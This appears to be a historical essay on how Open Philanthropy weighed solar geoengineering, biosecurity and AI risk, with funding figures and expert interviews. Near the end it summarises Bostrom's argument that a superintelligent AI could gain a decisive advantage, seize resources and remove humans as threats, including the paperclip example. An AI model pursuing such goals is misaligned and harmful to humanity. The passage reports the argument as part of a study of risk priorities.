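One of the two reasons Berger gave for funding work on solar geoengineering was that climate change might turn out much worse than expected, and the world might then need a fast response.

Open Philanthropy had studied the worst outcomes on a separate page about extreme climate risks. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific panel on the subject, judged that high emissions would be "likely" to warm the world by 2.4 to 6.4°C by 2100. From the panel's definition of "likely", Open Philanthropy inferred that there was a chance of around 10 per cent of warming above 6.4°C. Even a small chance matters, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. If damage is proportional to the square of the warming, a 10 per cent chance of 6.4°C is about as harmful as 2°C for certain:

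0.1 × 6.4² = 4.1, compared with 1 × 2² = 4

Open Philanthropy doubted that the square rule was well grounded and thought that damage at high temperatures could be far worse. But it noted that if the climate is extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, the full warming would take centuries, because the oceans absorb heat slowly. That would leave time to do the research later. GiveWell similarly acknowledged in 2013 that better tools and greater interest in future could far outweigh anything a donor achieved in the early years.

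Jane Long of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a danger that might give less warning. Rising temperatures could release methane, which would cause further warming. In notes published by GiveWell (2012), she said that scientists monitored the Arctic so poorly that they might not know if this had already begun.

The 2015 governance report gave about 10 per cent as the overall chance of more than 6.4°C of warming, without saying that this figure applies only to a world with high emissions. This omission made the case for geoengineering look stronger than it was.

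Later estimates of warming are much lower. The *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* says current policies will most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. Halstead puts the chance of more than 3.5°C at 1 in 20 and of more than 6°C at well below 1 per cent. *Good news on climate change*, a post by two writers who disagree about the size of the risk, also argues that extreme warming looks much less likely than it once did. Halstead's figures assume moderate emissions and rely on mainstream climate models, which some critics trust less than he does. Fortune (2022) reported that other scientists argued researchers were neglecting the worst outcomes.

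If Halstead is right, the emergency GiveWell had in mind is now improbable. Governments might still consider geoengineering to limit ordinary warming. J. S. Greenfield, a reader who commented on GiveWell's 2013 post, thought this was the better argument for research, because he saw no sign that governments would cut emissions enough to prevent even the expected harm.

### The risk that one country acts alone

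Berger's other reason was the danger of conflict. Some countries would gain much more from cooling than others, and even a small country might be able to afford it. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Klaus Keller on April 18, 2013* (2013), Keller, a geoscientist at Pennsylvania State University, asked who would decide on the right amount of cooling if it helped some people and harmed others.

The governance report described four ways in which the world could handle the technology badly:

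- Governments might not use it, or might use too little of it or start too late, when it could have safely reduced the harm from extreme warming.
- Someone might use it too soon or too much, or when it does more harm than good.
- Governments might use it successfully and then stop suddenly.
- Countries might fight over it.

Better governance could help in all four cases, so a donor could support it without wanting anyone to use the technology. GiveWell did not estimate how likely any country was to act alone, and listed this as an open question.

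In 2012 a Haida village in Canada and a businessman, Russ George, tried another kind of geoengineering by fertilising part of the ocean, apparently to increase the number of salmon. Andy Parker, a research fellow at Harvard, thought the project broke the spirit of international law but not the letter, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Andy Parker on May 20, 2013* (2013). The case shows that little prevented a small group from carrying out a single experiment. But cooling the planet would take years of continuous injections, so other countries would have time to notice and object, and a small country could hardly continue against the wishes of a powerful one.

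Scientists and governments could control research through codes of conduct, national laws or treaties. Long favoured starting with scientists, as in the 1970s, when researchers working on recombinant DNA agreed to limit their own experiments and the US government later adopted most of those limits. Other researchers cited by GiveWell replied that the problems with recombinant DNA were mainly technical, whereas many of the worries about geoengineering are political, so scientists could not settle them alone.

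In GiveWell's *A conversation with Bentley Allan on March 25, 2014* (2014), Allan, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, compared the field of geoengineering to climate research in about 1970. Serious negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets, began only in 1992. At that pace, an international agreement on geoengineering might take more than 30 years. Allan gave reasons it could be faster, including that the United Nations already had institutions for climate policy.

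### Whether research weakens emission cuts

The main objection to funding research was that governments could use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, gave a precedent in GiveWell's *A conversation with Clive Hamilton on December 16, 2013* (2013). Both of Australia's main parties had supported research on capturing and storing carbon dioxide, then cited it as proof of their commitment while weakening their plans to cut emissions directly. The research did not achieve what its advocates had promised, and Hamilton thought it might have delayed progress by ten years. He also feared that geoengineering would attract money from people who deny climate change, and that interest groups would promote it as an alternative to cutting emissions.

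Hamilton acknowledged that the Australian parties might have found another excuse. He also thought solar geoengineering was too controversial to provide much political cover. He did not oppose research that was open and publicly accountable. Parker said that even the most aggressive critics, when pressed, did not want to stop research.

In a call summarised by GiveWell (2012), Michael MacCracken of the Climate Institute, a research group in Washington, was more concerned that other countries would criticise the United States if it took up geoengineering before committing to cut emissions. He thought European governments could pay for research more easily because they had promised cuts.

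Berger thought that research might improve governance. The main objection to research was that it would undermine support for emission cuts. Berger considered this relatively unlikely, but that was a guess. He gave no evidence about the likelihood, and in 2015 GiveWell still listed the effect of public discussion on emission cuts as an open question.

GiveWell replied more fully to the "slippery slope" worry that a growing research field would gain supporters who then push to use the technology. It thought the benefits of good governance outweighed this risk. It also cited researchers who argued that not knowing whether solar geoengineering works had become more dangerous than studying it. Seth Baum, whom GiveWell had interviewed about catastrophic risks, commented on the 2013 post that the dispute often came from different world views, such as seeing geoengineering as clever or as hubris.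 More evidence might not settle such a dispute.

Hamilton and Long both told GiveWell that governance should be a high priority for donors, but they hoped for nearly opposite results. Long thought that many scientists avoided the field out of fear and that clear norms would encourage them to join it. Hamilton wanted governance to prevent a powerful lobby for geoengineering from forming. A donor who funded governance could therefore strengthen the lobby that Hamilton feared.

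### How much others were spending

To find out how neglected the field was, Berger (2013), in *Global funding for geoengineering research*, started with a list of publicly funded projects compiled by Parker and David Keith, a Harvard geoengineering researcher. He added American grants and other projects that GiveWell knew about, then used an online geoengineering group to find projects he had missed.

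The total came to about $11 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments. GiveWell thought this estimate was probably too low, even though it included the full value of some grants that were only partly about solar geoengineering. The survey counted three projects of unknown size as zero, and it left out general university funding and research that went by another name. In 2011, for example, American scientists released particles off the coast of California to measure their effect on clouds, but did not call the experiment geoengineering.

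Parker separately estimated that governments had committed $20 million to $25 million in total, much of it over several years. If the projects lasted two or three years on average, this would be about $7 million to $12 million a year, close to Berger's figure.

By October 2015 GiveWell's spreadsheet showed only about $7 million a year in funding. The spreadsheet dropped projects automatically when they ended, and GiveWell had not searched extensively for new ones, so this figure is not good evidence that the field had shrunk. Hardly any of the money was private. Bill Gates, the largest private donor GiveWell knew of, had given $4.6 million in total for geoengineering research of all kinds.

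### Why it never became a programme

Berger ranked solar geoengineering second among the catastrophic risks in June 2014, but Open Philanthropy never built a programme around it. The lack of money that made the field attractive also meant there were few people to fund. Allan counted fewer than ten major laboratories, and GiveWell knew of no charity that was raising money to work systematically on the main questions.

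It was unclear whether more money would bring in more researchers. Philip Rasch, a climate modeller at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, thought it would, and he knew roughly a dozen professors at the University of Washington who were eager to work on the subject. But he also told GiveWell (2012) that he had an unfilled research post on geoengineering. Most of his other young researchers did not want to work on the subject because they feared being labelled "mad scientists".

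MacCracken described a successful private effort in a related field, in which a wealthy donor paid for roughly 30 young researchers to study abrupt climate change and brought them together at annual conferences. It was hard to find government money to continue the work. Rasch put the cost of one such researcher at $100,000 to $150,000 a year. At that rate, $5 million a year, the smallest budget Open Philanthropy had in mind for a new cause, would have paid for 33 to 50 of them.

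Money was therefore not the main obstacle. In early 2015 Open Philanthropy was unsure whether building the field would be wise or efficient, since it would have to interest people who were not looking for funding. Some experts had also feared in 2013 that a new funder's attention would make risky interventions more likely. GiveWell had tried working with a consultant, but by 2015 Open Philanthropy would hire a specialist only if it found an "outstanding fit", and it never did. It prioritized hiring for biosecurity, and later that year chose to focus on biosecurity and AI.

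### The grants it made instead

The first grant, in July 2015, was $500,000 over two years to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, which Parker ran part-time. Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative — General Support* explains that the group took no position on the technology and wanted experts in developing countries to take part in decisions about it. The budget included $145,000 for seven meetings in regions from the Caribbean to South Asia. Open Philanthropy accepted that the meetings might build more support for solar geoengineering than it deserved.

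Harvard received a much larger grant in 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.5 million over five years for a research programme led by Keith and the economist Gernot Wagner. The plans included testing the main objection by studying whether people in the United States, Germany and India became more or less willing to pay for emission cuts after learning about solar geoengineering. Open Philanthropy worried that the programme might not need its money, but estimated an 80 per cent chance that in ten years it would consider the grant a success.

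Parker and Keith had also supplied the list of grants behind GiveWell's funding survey, which helped to show that the field was short of money, and both later received funding themselves. The survey is still fairly trustworthy because GiveWell published the list for anyone to check.

Most of the other grants were for governance:

- $76,234 to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment for a meeting of academics. Open Philanthropy noted at the time that the subject was not one of its main focus areas.
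- $776,095 to the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 2017, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"*.
- $2 million more to Parker's group in September 2017, partly for a new fund to help scientists in developing countries model the effects on their own regions, as Open Philanthropy reported.
- $7 million over three years to the same group, by then called the Degrees Initiative, in Open Philanthropy's *The Degrees Initiative — General Support (2021)* (2021).
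- About $616,000 to an international commission on what to do if warming exceeds 1.5°C, which covered solar geoengineering among other measures, according to Open Philanthropy.
- $200,000 to American University for an initiative led by Shuchi Talati on governance in developing countries. Longterm Wiki's *American University — Solar Geoengineering Initiative* gives this updated figure; the original grant was $100,000.

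These eight grants total about $13.7 million. At $5 million a year, a programme would have spent $30 million between 2015 and 2021 alone.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

In 2013 GiveWell asked how likely major funders were to enter the field, and left the question open. Major funders have since entered it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body, set aside £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2025)* (Geoengineering News, 2025) reports that the agency awarded £45 million of this to 21 projects, five of which planned small outdoor experiments. In 2012 another British project cancelled a plan to pump a couple of bathtubs of water up a hose to a balloon, mainly because of problems with permissions and intellectual property.

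Private funding has also grown. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) reports that foundation giving peaked sharply in 2024 and 2025, and names Open Philanthropy among the regular funders. The Simons Foundation started a $50 million fund, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*. Geoengineering Monitor also calculated that total funding almost tripled between 2024 and 2025, mostly because of public money. The group campaigns against geoengineering and has reason to emphasise the growth, but its figures up to 2024 come from the German government's environment agency.

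Later funders have overtaken Open Philanthropy's spending, as GiveWell had feared. The British programme alone is worth about five times as much as all of Open Philanthropy's grants. Those grants seem to have mattered most in developing countries. The *SRM Funding Overview* found that 22 of the 34 countries with funding were in the Global South. They received only a small fraction of the money, and more than half of their share came from the Degrees Initiative. The Degrees Initiative has supported research in 27 developing countries since 2018, according to its *Expansion Grants*. Its 2025 conference drew 300 people from 49 countries, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (October'2025)* (2025). This goes well beyond the "reasonably well-attended" meetings that Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2015, but it does not show that governments will make better decisions.

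Governance has developed much more slowly than research. In 2024 Switzerland withdrew a proposal for the United Nations to study the subject because governments could not agree on it. Private companies have gone ahead without international rules. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in response. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. GiveWell's governance report had mainly covered scientists and governments, and contained little about companies with a product to sell.

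## Biosecurity and why it became a main focus

Unlike solar geoengineering, biosecurity already had research centres, laboratories and government agencies with billions of dollars to spend. Open Philanthropy still ranked it first among the catastrophic risks in early 2015 and began looking for a full-time specialist to run the work.

### What the investigation covered

GiveWell's shallow investigation *Biosecurity* (January 2014) covers natural pandemics, biological weapons (including their use by terrorists) and dual-use research, which is done for good purposes but could cause a disaster through accident or deliberate misuse. GiveWell left out ongoing health problems such as malaria because it was interested in unlikely events that could affect the whole world.

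The analysts spoke to four people. Tom Inglesby ran the Center for Health Security at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and Michael Osterholm ran an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Paula Olsiewski and Jennifer Olsen worked for foundations, Olsiewski at Sloan and Olsen at the Skoll Global Threats Fund.

GiveWell found no systematic estimates of the risks. Inglesby thought people should treat the probability of a biological attack or a flu pandemic as "indeterminate", because nobody knew enough to put a low number on it. GiveWell guessed that natural pandemics were then the largest threat, but that new biotechnology could become a larger one. Osterholm thought the weapons terrorists were most likely to use would do less harm than a flu pandemic. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, for example, and the United States had a stockpile of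 smallpox vaccine.

Howie Lempel took over the investigation later in 2014. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Lempel's *Howie Lempel on why we aren’t worried enough about the next pandemic* (2017), he said the staff judged the size of the danger by looking for events that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a short time. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population. The same share of the 2017 population would be about 225 million to 375 million people.

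If such a pandemic happens once a century on average, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years is 63 per cent, far above Berger's figure for a catastrophic eruption. But one pandemic is weak evidence of how often they happen, and the experts Lempel consulted disagreed about whether the same virus would be as deadly today. Hospitals can now save more patients, but people also travel more. In 2009 a new flu spread from Mexico to 42 other countries within a month of its discovery.

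Lempel worried more about pandemics that people might cause. In 2011 researchers announced that they had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for humans. About half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, though doctors probably missed many mild cases. In Lempel's worst case, a virus this deadly would infect half the world and kill a quarter of humanity. He did not think anyone had made such a virus, and nobody knew whether the ferret strain would spread between people.

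He also thought that evolution might limit how bad a natural pandemic could be, since a virus that kills all its hosts cannot keep spreading. In GiveWell's *Conversation with Marc Lipsitch about biosecurity, January 29, 2014* (2014), Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called this kind of reasoning too optimistic, because a virus that takes two weeks to kill someone may have spread to others by then. If Lipsitch is right, nature could also produce some of the worst pandemics.

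### What the experts thought was missing

In GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013), Inglesby described a field that had grown quickly and then shrunk. Before 2001, security funders and health funders each saw biological threats as the other field's problem, so hardly anyone paid for the work. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that autumn changed this. But no prominent attack followed, and by 2013 the budget of the federal agencies working on biosecurity was about half what it had been five years earlier. Experienced people were leaving, and few members of Congress took much interest.

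Inglesby thought American hospitals could cope with a disaster the size of the Boston Marathon bombing but not with a large pandemic. The country was best prepared for flu, because the government had spent eight years developing vaccines and antiviral drugs. Many other diseases had no vaccine or medicine. He wanted better systems for detecting outbreaks, and factories that could quickly make a vaccine for whatever disease appeared.

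Lipsitch most wanted an independent study of the risks and benefits of experiments like the one with ferrets. The US Department of Health and Human Services funded such experiments, and its own guidance called for a risk assessment beforehand, but it had not published one. The officials who might pay for a study also funded the experiments, so there was an obvious role for a private donor.

He had less faith in some kinds of disease surveillance. The genetic sequence of a flu strain found in birds typically took a year to become public, and he doubted that even a system a hundred times better would reveal dangerous strains in time. He thought it would be more useful to monitor people, partly by combining data that hospitals and insurers already collected.

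Gigi Gronvall, a colleague of Inglesby's, spoke to the staff that autumn about dual-use research. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, October 6, 2014* (2014), she said that American policy covered only a short list of pathogens, which other rules already controlled tightly. She worried more about researchers whose work did not look dangerous. She thought improving safety procedures would be easier than stopping risky research, and that foundations could help most by paying for such procedures.

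Gronvall advised against concentrating on the flu experiments because earlier alarms of this kind had soon passed, but Lipsitch worried about those experiments more than any other dual-use research. Gronvall also said that experts did not agree on policy, so Open Philanthropy could not simply adopt the field's conventional wisdom.

### Preparing for natural and engineered pandemics together

Open Philanthropy said it ranked biosecurity highly partly because some preparations would help against both natural pandemics in the near future and engineered ones later. It also thought work on long-term risks might be easier to sustain if it had benefits people could see sooner, such as faster detection of ordinary outbreaks.

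*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) supports the claim that preparations for extreme and smaller risks overlap. Ordinary health spending probably lowers the risk of extinction a little, and much of the spending against extreme risks would also help with smaller ones.

But the overlap is only partial. A faster way to make vaccines could help against either kind of pandemic, but stricter laboratory rules would not stop a virus that spreads from birds to people, and a stockpile of flu drugs would be little use against an engineered disease other than flu. Lipsitch was not sure that anyone could do much about the long-term dangers of synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, before they became real threats. If little could be done, preparations that helped against both kinds of pandemic were among the few options a donor had.

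Open Philanthropy mainly worried that the short-run benefits could pull work away from the worst cases. Lempel thought that general spending on public health was useful, but that a donor who cared only about the worst pandemics would not fund most of it.

So far the programme has moved in the opposite direction. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, focuses on engineered threats. Its core priorities exclude broad disease-detection systems, rapid diagnostic tests and new kinds of medical treatment, although these would also help in an ordinary pandemic. But they include masks and air filters, which protect people whatever the origin of the disease.

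### Influencing government spending

The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012. GiveWell suspected that advocacy might achieve the most, because a small donor could influence how the government used this money.

The $5.6 billion figure exaggerates how much money there was to influence. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, a later copy of the investigation, notes that only $478.3 million of it, less than 9 per cent, went to programmes devoted entirely to biosecurity. The rest paid for programmes that also had other aims, such as scientific research and general disaster preparation. If a donor spent $5 million a year and persuaded the government to spend 1 per cent of the full $5.6 billion better, the improved spending would total $56 million, about 11 times the cost. If the donor could influence only the dedicated programmes, it would total $4.8 million, slightly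 less than the cost.

The mixture of aims also helps explain why government spending was a weaker argument against funding biosecurity than against funding asteroid work. NASA's surveys were doing almost exactly what a donor would have wanted, whereas most of the biosecurity budget was not specifically for preventing the worst pandemics. Lempel added that Congress renews most agencies' funding every few years, which makes it hard for the agencies to plan for unlikely disasters. He thought private money was needed for advocacy, which governments often cannot pay for.

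In 2014 there was little evidence that advocacy would work. A 2011 report from a research centre led by former senators had given the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. Open Philanthropy later noted that the report seemed not to have changed policy much.

### The foundations that had left

The Sloan Foundation had been the leading private funder of biosecurity, spending about $44 million between 2000 and 2010, or roughly $4 million a year. After Sloan ended its programme, Skoll was the only foundation GiveWell knew of with a dedicated biosecurity programme. Skoll spent about $1.5 million in 2011, about a twentieth of what foundations spent each year on nuclear security.

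Biosecurity was less neglected if disease surveillance counts as part of it. The Rockefeller Foundation had a $21 million programme for surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011, probably more per year than Sloan had spent. Olsiewski told GiveWell that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding biosecurity, but a year later Gronvall listed it as a current funder of dual-use research.

Several of the people who described the shortage had a stake in the matter. Inglesby and Gronvall worked for a centre that Sloan had supported, and Olsiewski worked for Sloan. But Open Philanthropy soon had better evidence of the shortage, when it watched a panel of well-known former officials fail to raise a few hundred thousand dollars.

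The meaning of Sloan's departure is less clear. A donor might leave because the work was not succeeding, which would be a warning to anyone thinking of taking that donor's place. Inglesby attributed the general loss of interest to the fact that people do not want to think about safety systems until something goes wrong, and that this subject is frightening.

### Why it needed a specialist

Open Philanthropy thought biosecurity was better suited to a full-time hire than any other risk it ranked highly. A donor could work with local health departments, national governments, international bodies, charities or companies, on dangers that might be a year or several decades away, and the staff did not think they knew enough to choose among these options.

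The disagreements between the experts support this, as does the number of organisations a specialist could work with. Inglesby's centre alone had 28 staff and an annual budget of about $6 million, almost three times the combined budget of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Biosecurity's complexity gave Open Philanthropy a reason to hire someone if it entered the field, but also made mistakes more likely and good grants harder to recognise. The reason to enter was instead that the risk looked large and the staff were "fairly convinced" that real opportunities existed to reduce it.

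### The effect of Ebola

The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa meant that other funders might take an interest in biosecurity, which would weaken the claim that philanthropists neglected it. Open Philanthropy found it hard to predict whether they would. It expected new money to crowd some parts of the field more than others, and said it would be surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work.

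The available evidence suggests it was right. Osterholm wrote in *Global Health Security* (2017) that the world still needed more political will to prepare for epidemics, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had deployed staff more than 3,500 times during the outbreak. Lempel said the same year that almost nobody was funding think tanks or policy advocacy. Both men wanted more work on pandemics, so they were not neutral.

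### The Blue Ribbon Study Panel

One of Open Philanthropy's first biosecurity grants gave $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Former senator Joe Lieberman and former secretary of homeland security Tom Ridge led the panel, which held four meetings in Washington with officials and experts. It planned to publish recommendations for US policy in October 2015.

Open Philanthropy heard about the panel in November 2014. By early February the panel had held two meetings but raised only about $125,000 of the $570,000 it expected to spend, and it postponed its third meeting. Good Ventures promised a grant that month. Open Philanthropy guessed that without the grant, the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and published a shorter report.

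All the panel's early money came from the biodefence industry, which had an interest in higher government spending. One panel member, Jim Greenwood, also ran the biotechnology industry's trade association. The grant paid for more than half of the budget, which made the panel less dependent on industry. About $196,000 of the budget was for fees for meeting participants, and $104,000 was for public relations.

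Open Philanthropy hoped to learn from the grant as well as to change policy. The panel would show which policies a varied group of experts considered most important, and Lempel could meet people in the field at its meetings.

Open Philanthropy also expected its aims to differ somewhat from the panel's. The panel wanted to protect the United States, while Open Philanthropy wanted to protect everyone. The panel probably also cared more about weapons such as anthrax, which could kill many people but not start a pandemic. Open Philanthropy still expected to see the panel's recommendations as improvements.

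The panel published its report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, and its members met Vice President Joe Biden. Congress held several hearings, and Lempel thought some members of Congress might champion the cause. He called these early signs "incredibly successful", but he had recommended the grant and did not name a policy that the panel had changed. The hearings and the meeting with Biden show that the panel got the attention it wanted, but a new law or budget would be stronger evidence of success.

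Open Philanthropy renewed the grant so that the panel could check whether the government had acted on its advice. The panel later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. According to Longterm Wiki, it received another $4.6 million in January 2025, about 15 times the original grant.

### The specialist and the first grants

The search for a specialist took most of 2015. Around the end of the year, Open Philanthropy chose Jaime Yassif, who had worked on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program at the US Department of Defense. She had also worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and control outbreaks. Her career profile on The Org lists her time at Open Philanthropy as 2016 to 2018.

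Yassif managed about $40 million in grants. According to *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography published by the US Congress, the grants paid for new biosecurity programmes at several leading think tanks and helped establish the Global Health Security Index, which compares how well countries are prepared. The think-tank programmes filled a gap that Inglesby had described in 2013, when researchers were losing funding for independent work that could inform government.

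Gronvall had suggested that foundations teach amateur biologists about security. An early grant followed similar advice by funding the safety team of iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. The team would train students in safe working habits before they went on to more dangerous research. In 2017 Lempel thought it was too early to judge the result.

*Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), claims that the $40 million Yassif spent at Open Philanthropy "rebuilt the field". NTI is not an independent judge, because it had hired Yassif after she left Open Philanthropy and had announced her arrival together with a $1.9 million Open Philanthropy grant for her work at NTI. But she had spent the $40 million in about three years, while Sloan had taken a decade to spend $44 million, so the field certainly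 had more private money than before.

### COVID-19 as a test

Introducing his interview with Lempel in August 2017, Wiblin said a pandemic was the natural disaster most likely to kill more than 10 million people in the next 20 years. COVID-19 killed more than that within five years. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts the toll over five years in the tens of millions. The pandemic also cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars.

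This supports GiveWell's guess that pandemics were a serious near-term threat, but it is weaker evidence that they threaten civilisation. Fifteen million people were about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, whereas the 1918 pandemic killed at least 3 per cent. COVID-19 fell well short of the hundreds of millions of deaths that Lempel and his colleagues used as their test.

Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, called COVID-19 a "warning shot" for something that could be substantially worse. That may be true, but the argument depends mainly on what people might do with biotechnology, and one pandemic is not enough evidence to confirm or refute it.

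Yassif and her colleagues also wrote that the world had been "woefully unprepared". Open Philanthropy had been funding biosecurity for almost five years when the pandemic began. Its $40 million was less than 1 per cent of what the US government had spent in 2012 alone, so it would be unfair to expect that money to prepare the world for a pandemic. But part of the case for biosecurity was that a small donor could improve how governments used much larger sums, and there was little sign of this by 2020.

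The first edition of the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

### Why biosecurity kept its place when AI rose

In early 2015, Open Philanthropy already thought AI might be the only risk more threatening than biosecurity, and later that year it made AI a priority too. Its reasons for choosing biosecurity did not depend on AI being less dangerous, and it could pursue both because a specialist could run the biosecurity programme while other staff learned about AI.

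Much later, *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, a forum post advertising jobs on the biosecurity team, gave another reason. It said that the risks from AI may be larger, but that the strategy for reducing biological risks is "much clearer" and probably more tractable. It also said that the field severely lacks people with the talent to carry out the strategy, so it is not obvious how much more money the field could use well.

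Spending on both causes has since grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Biosecurity | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | Over $150 million by September | On course for over $1 billion |

In 2024 and 2025, biosecurity received a little under a fifth as much money as this AI work. It remains a main focus but is no longer the first priority, at least by spending. Coefficient Giving's page for the programme lists a total of more than $260 million since it began, which is probably out of date because the spending in the table and Yassif's grants add up to about $285 million.

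AI is also one reason the biosecurity budget is growing. Coefficient Giving now counts viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest risks to humanity. It wants to fund tests of whether AI systems could help people develop biological weapons, and safeguards to prevent this. In 2014 GiveWell expected new technology to reduce the training needed to make a dangerous pathogen, but did not mention AI as a possible cause.

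## Artificial intelligence, from a disputed candidate to a priority

When Berger ranked the catastrophic risks in June 2014, he put AI third, behind biosecurity and solar geoengineering. This was his least settled choice. GiveWell had not yet written a report on AI, and the staff disagreed about how likely it was to become a priority. Berger was not confident that it belonged above some of the risks he had left out.

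### The disagreement between Berger and Karnofsky

Berger thought machines might outperform people at nearly all intellectual work within decades, though nobody could forecast this with confidence. The possible harms included unemployment, accidents, crime and "extremely powerful autonomous agents", meaning AI systems that pursue goals on their own. He thought the rapid development of such agents could conceivably be a global catastrophe, but did not regard accidents or crime as potential catastrophes on that scale.

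Most academic AI researchers seemed not to see these agents as a substantial risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook, did, among others. Berger would normally have deferred to the majority, but he hesitated because he had never seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified their lack of concern. He thought a donor could usefully pay for one, even if it concluded that the majority was right. He also guessed that AI would need less money than biosecurity or geoengineering.

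Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that expert opinion gave some reason to think there was little useful preparation to do yet. But he thought the stakes were large enough to justify the work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a donor spends $5 million a year for ten years, and this has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the deaths of 7 billion people. The donor would save an expected 70,000 lives at about $700 each, which is less than it costs to save a life with bed nets. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the cost rises to about $70,000 per life. The argument therefore needs some reason, beyond the size of the stakes, to believe that the chance is not extremely small.

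Karnofsky also asked why the experts were inactive. They might have had "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or they might have been neglecting work that had a reasonable chance of helping. He knew of no well-funded, full-time effort, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, to work out what preparations were possible. He guessed that the work was being neglected, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

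The two men agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about how far to trust a majority that had not published its reasons, and about how much high stakes could make up for doubt. Berger wrote mainly about whether researchers saw a danger, and Karnofsky about whether they thought anyone could usefully prepare for it. A researcher could believe in the danger and still think it was decades too early to do anything about it.

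### The plan to ask computer scientists

GiveWell's staff had known the arguments for years. They first spoke to MIRI in 2011, when it was called the Singularity Institute, and mainly wanted to learn why mainstream computer scientists had responded so little to its arguments. Between February and April 2014 they interviewed three computer scientists: Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University.

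Later that year, Open Philanthropy planned to ask computer scientists about the arguments in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued in three steps that advanced AI could cause human extinction:

1. A machine that matched human intelligence might soon far exceed it. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-speed transition was more likely than a slow one. The first such machine could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
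2. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A machine could be far cleverer than any person and want only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom thought this would be easier to build than a machine that valued human welfare.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and remove threats. People might be a threat, and their bodies contain useful atoms.

In his best-known example, a machine designed to manage a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Its designers chose the goal badly, and the machine pursues it exactly as given.

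A critic could reject any of these steps, so interviews might have shown where mainstream researchers disagreed. But Open Philanthropy paused the investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. Howie Lempel attended the conference with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy on science.

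The pause saved time, but in an interview the staff could choose the expert and ask about a particular step of the argument, while the conference organisers chose the guests and the programme. In 2015 GiveWell listed three published interviews with senior computer scientists. All three interviews date from before the pause, and all three men attended the conference, so it was not an independent check on the interviews.

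### The conference and the open letter

About 80 people attended a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers included Russell, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, helped pay for it. Sessions covered law, economics, and how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke at another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" No journalists attended, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission.

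The institute announced an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Thousands more signed later. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the most prominent researchers in machine learning.

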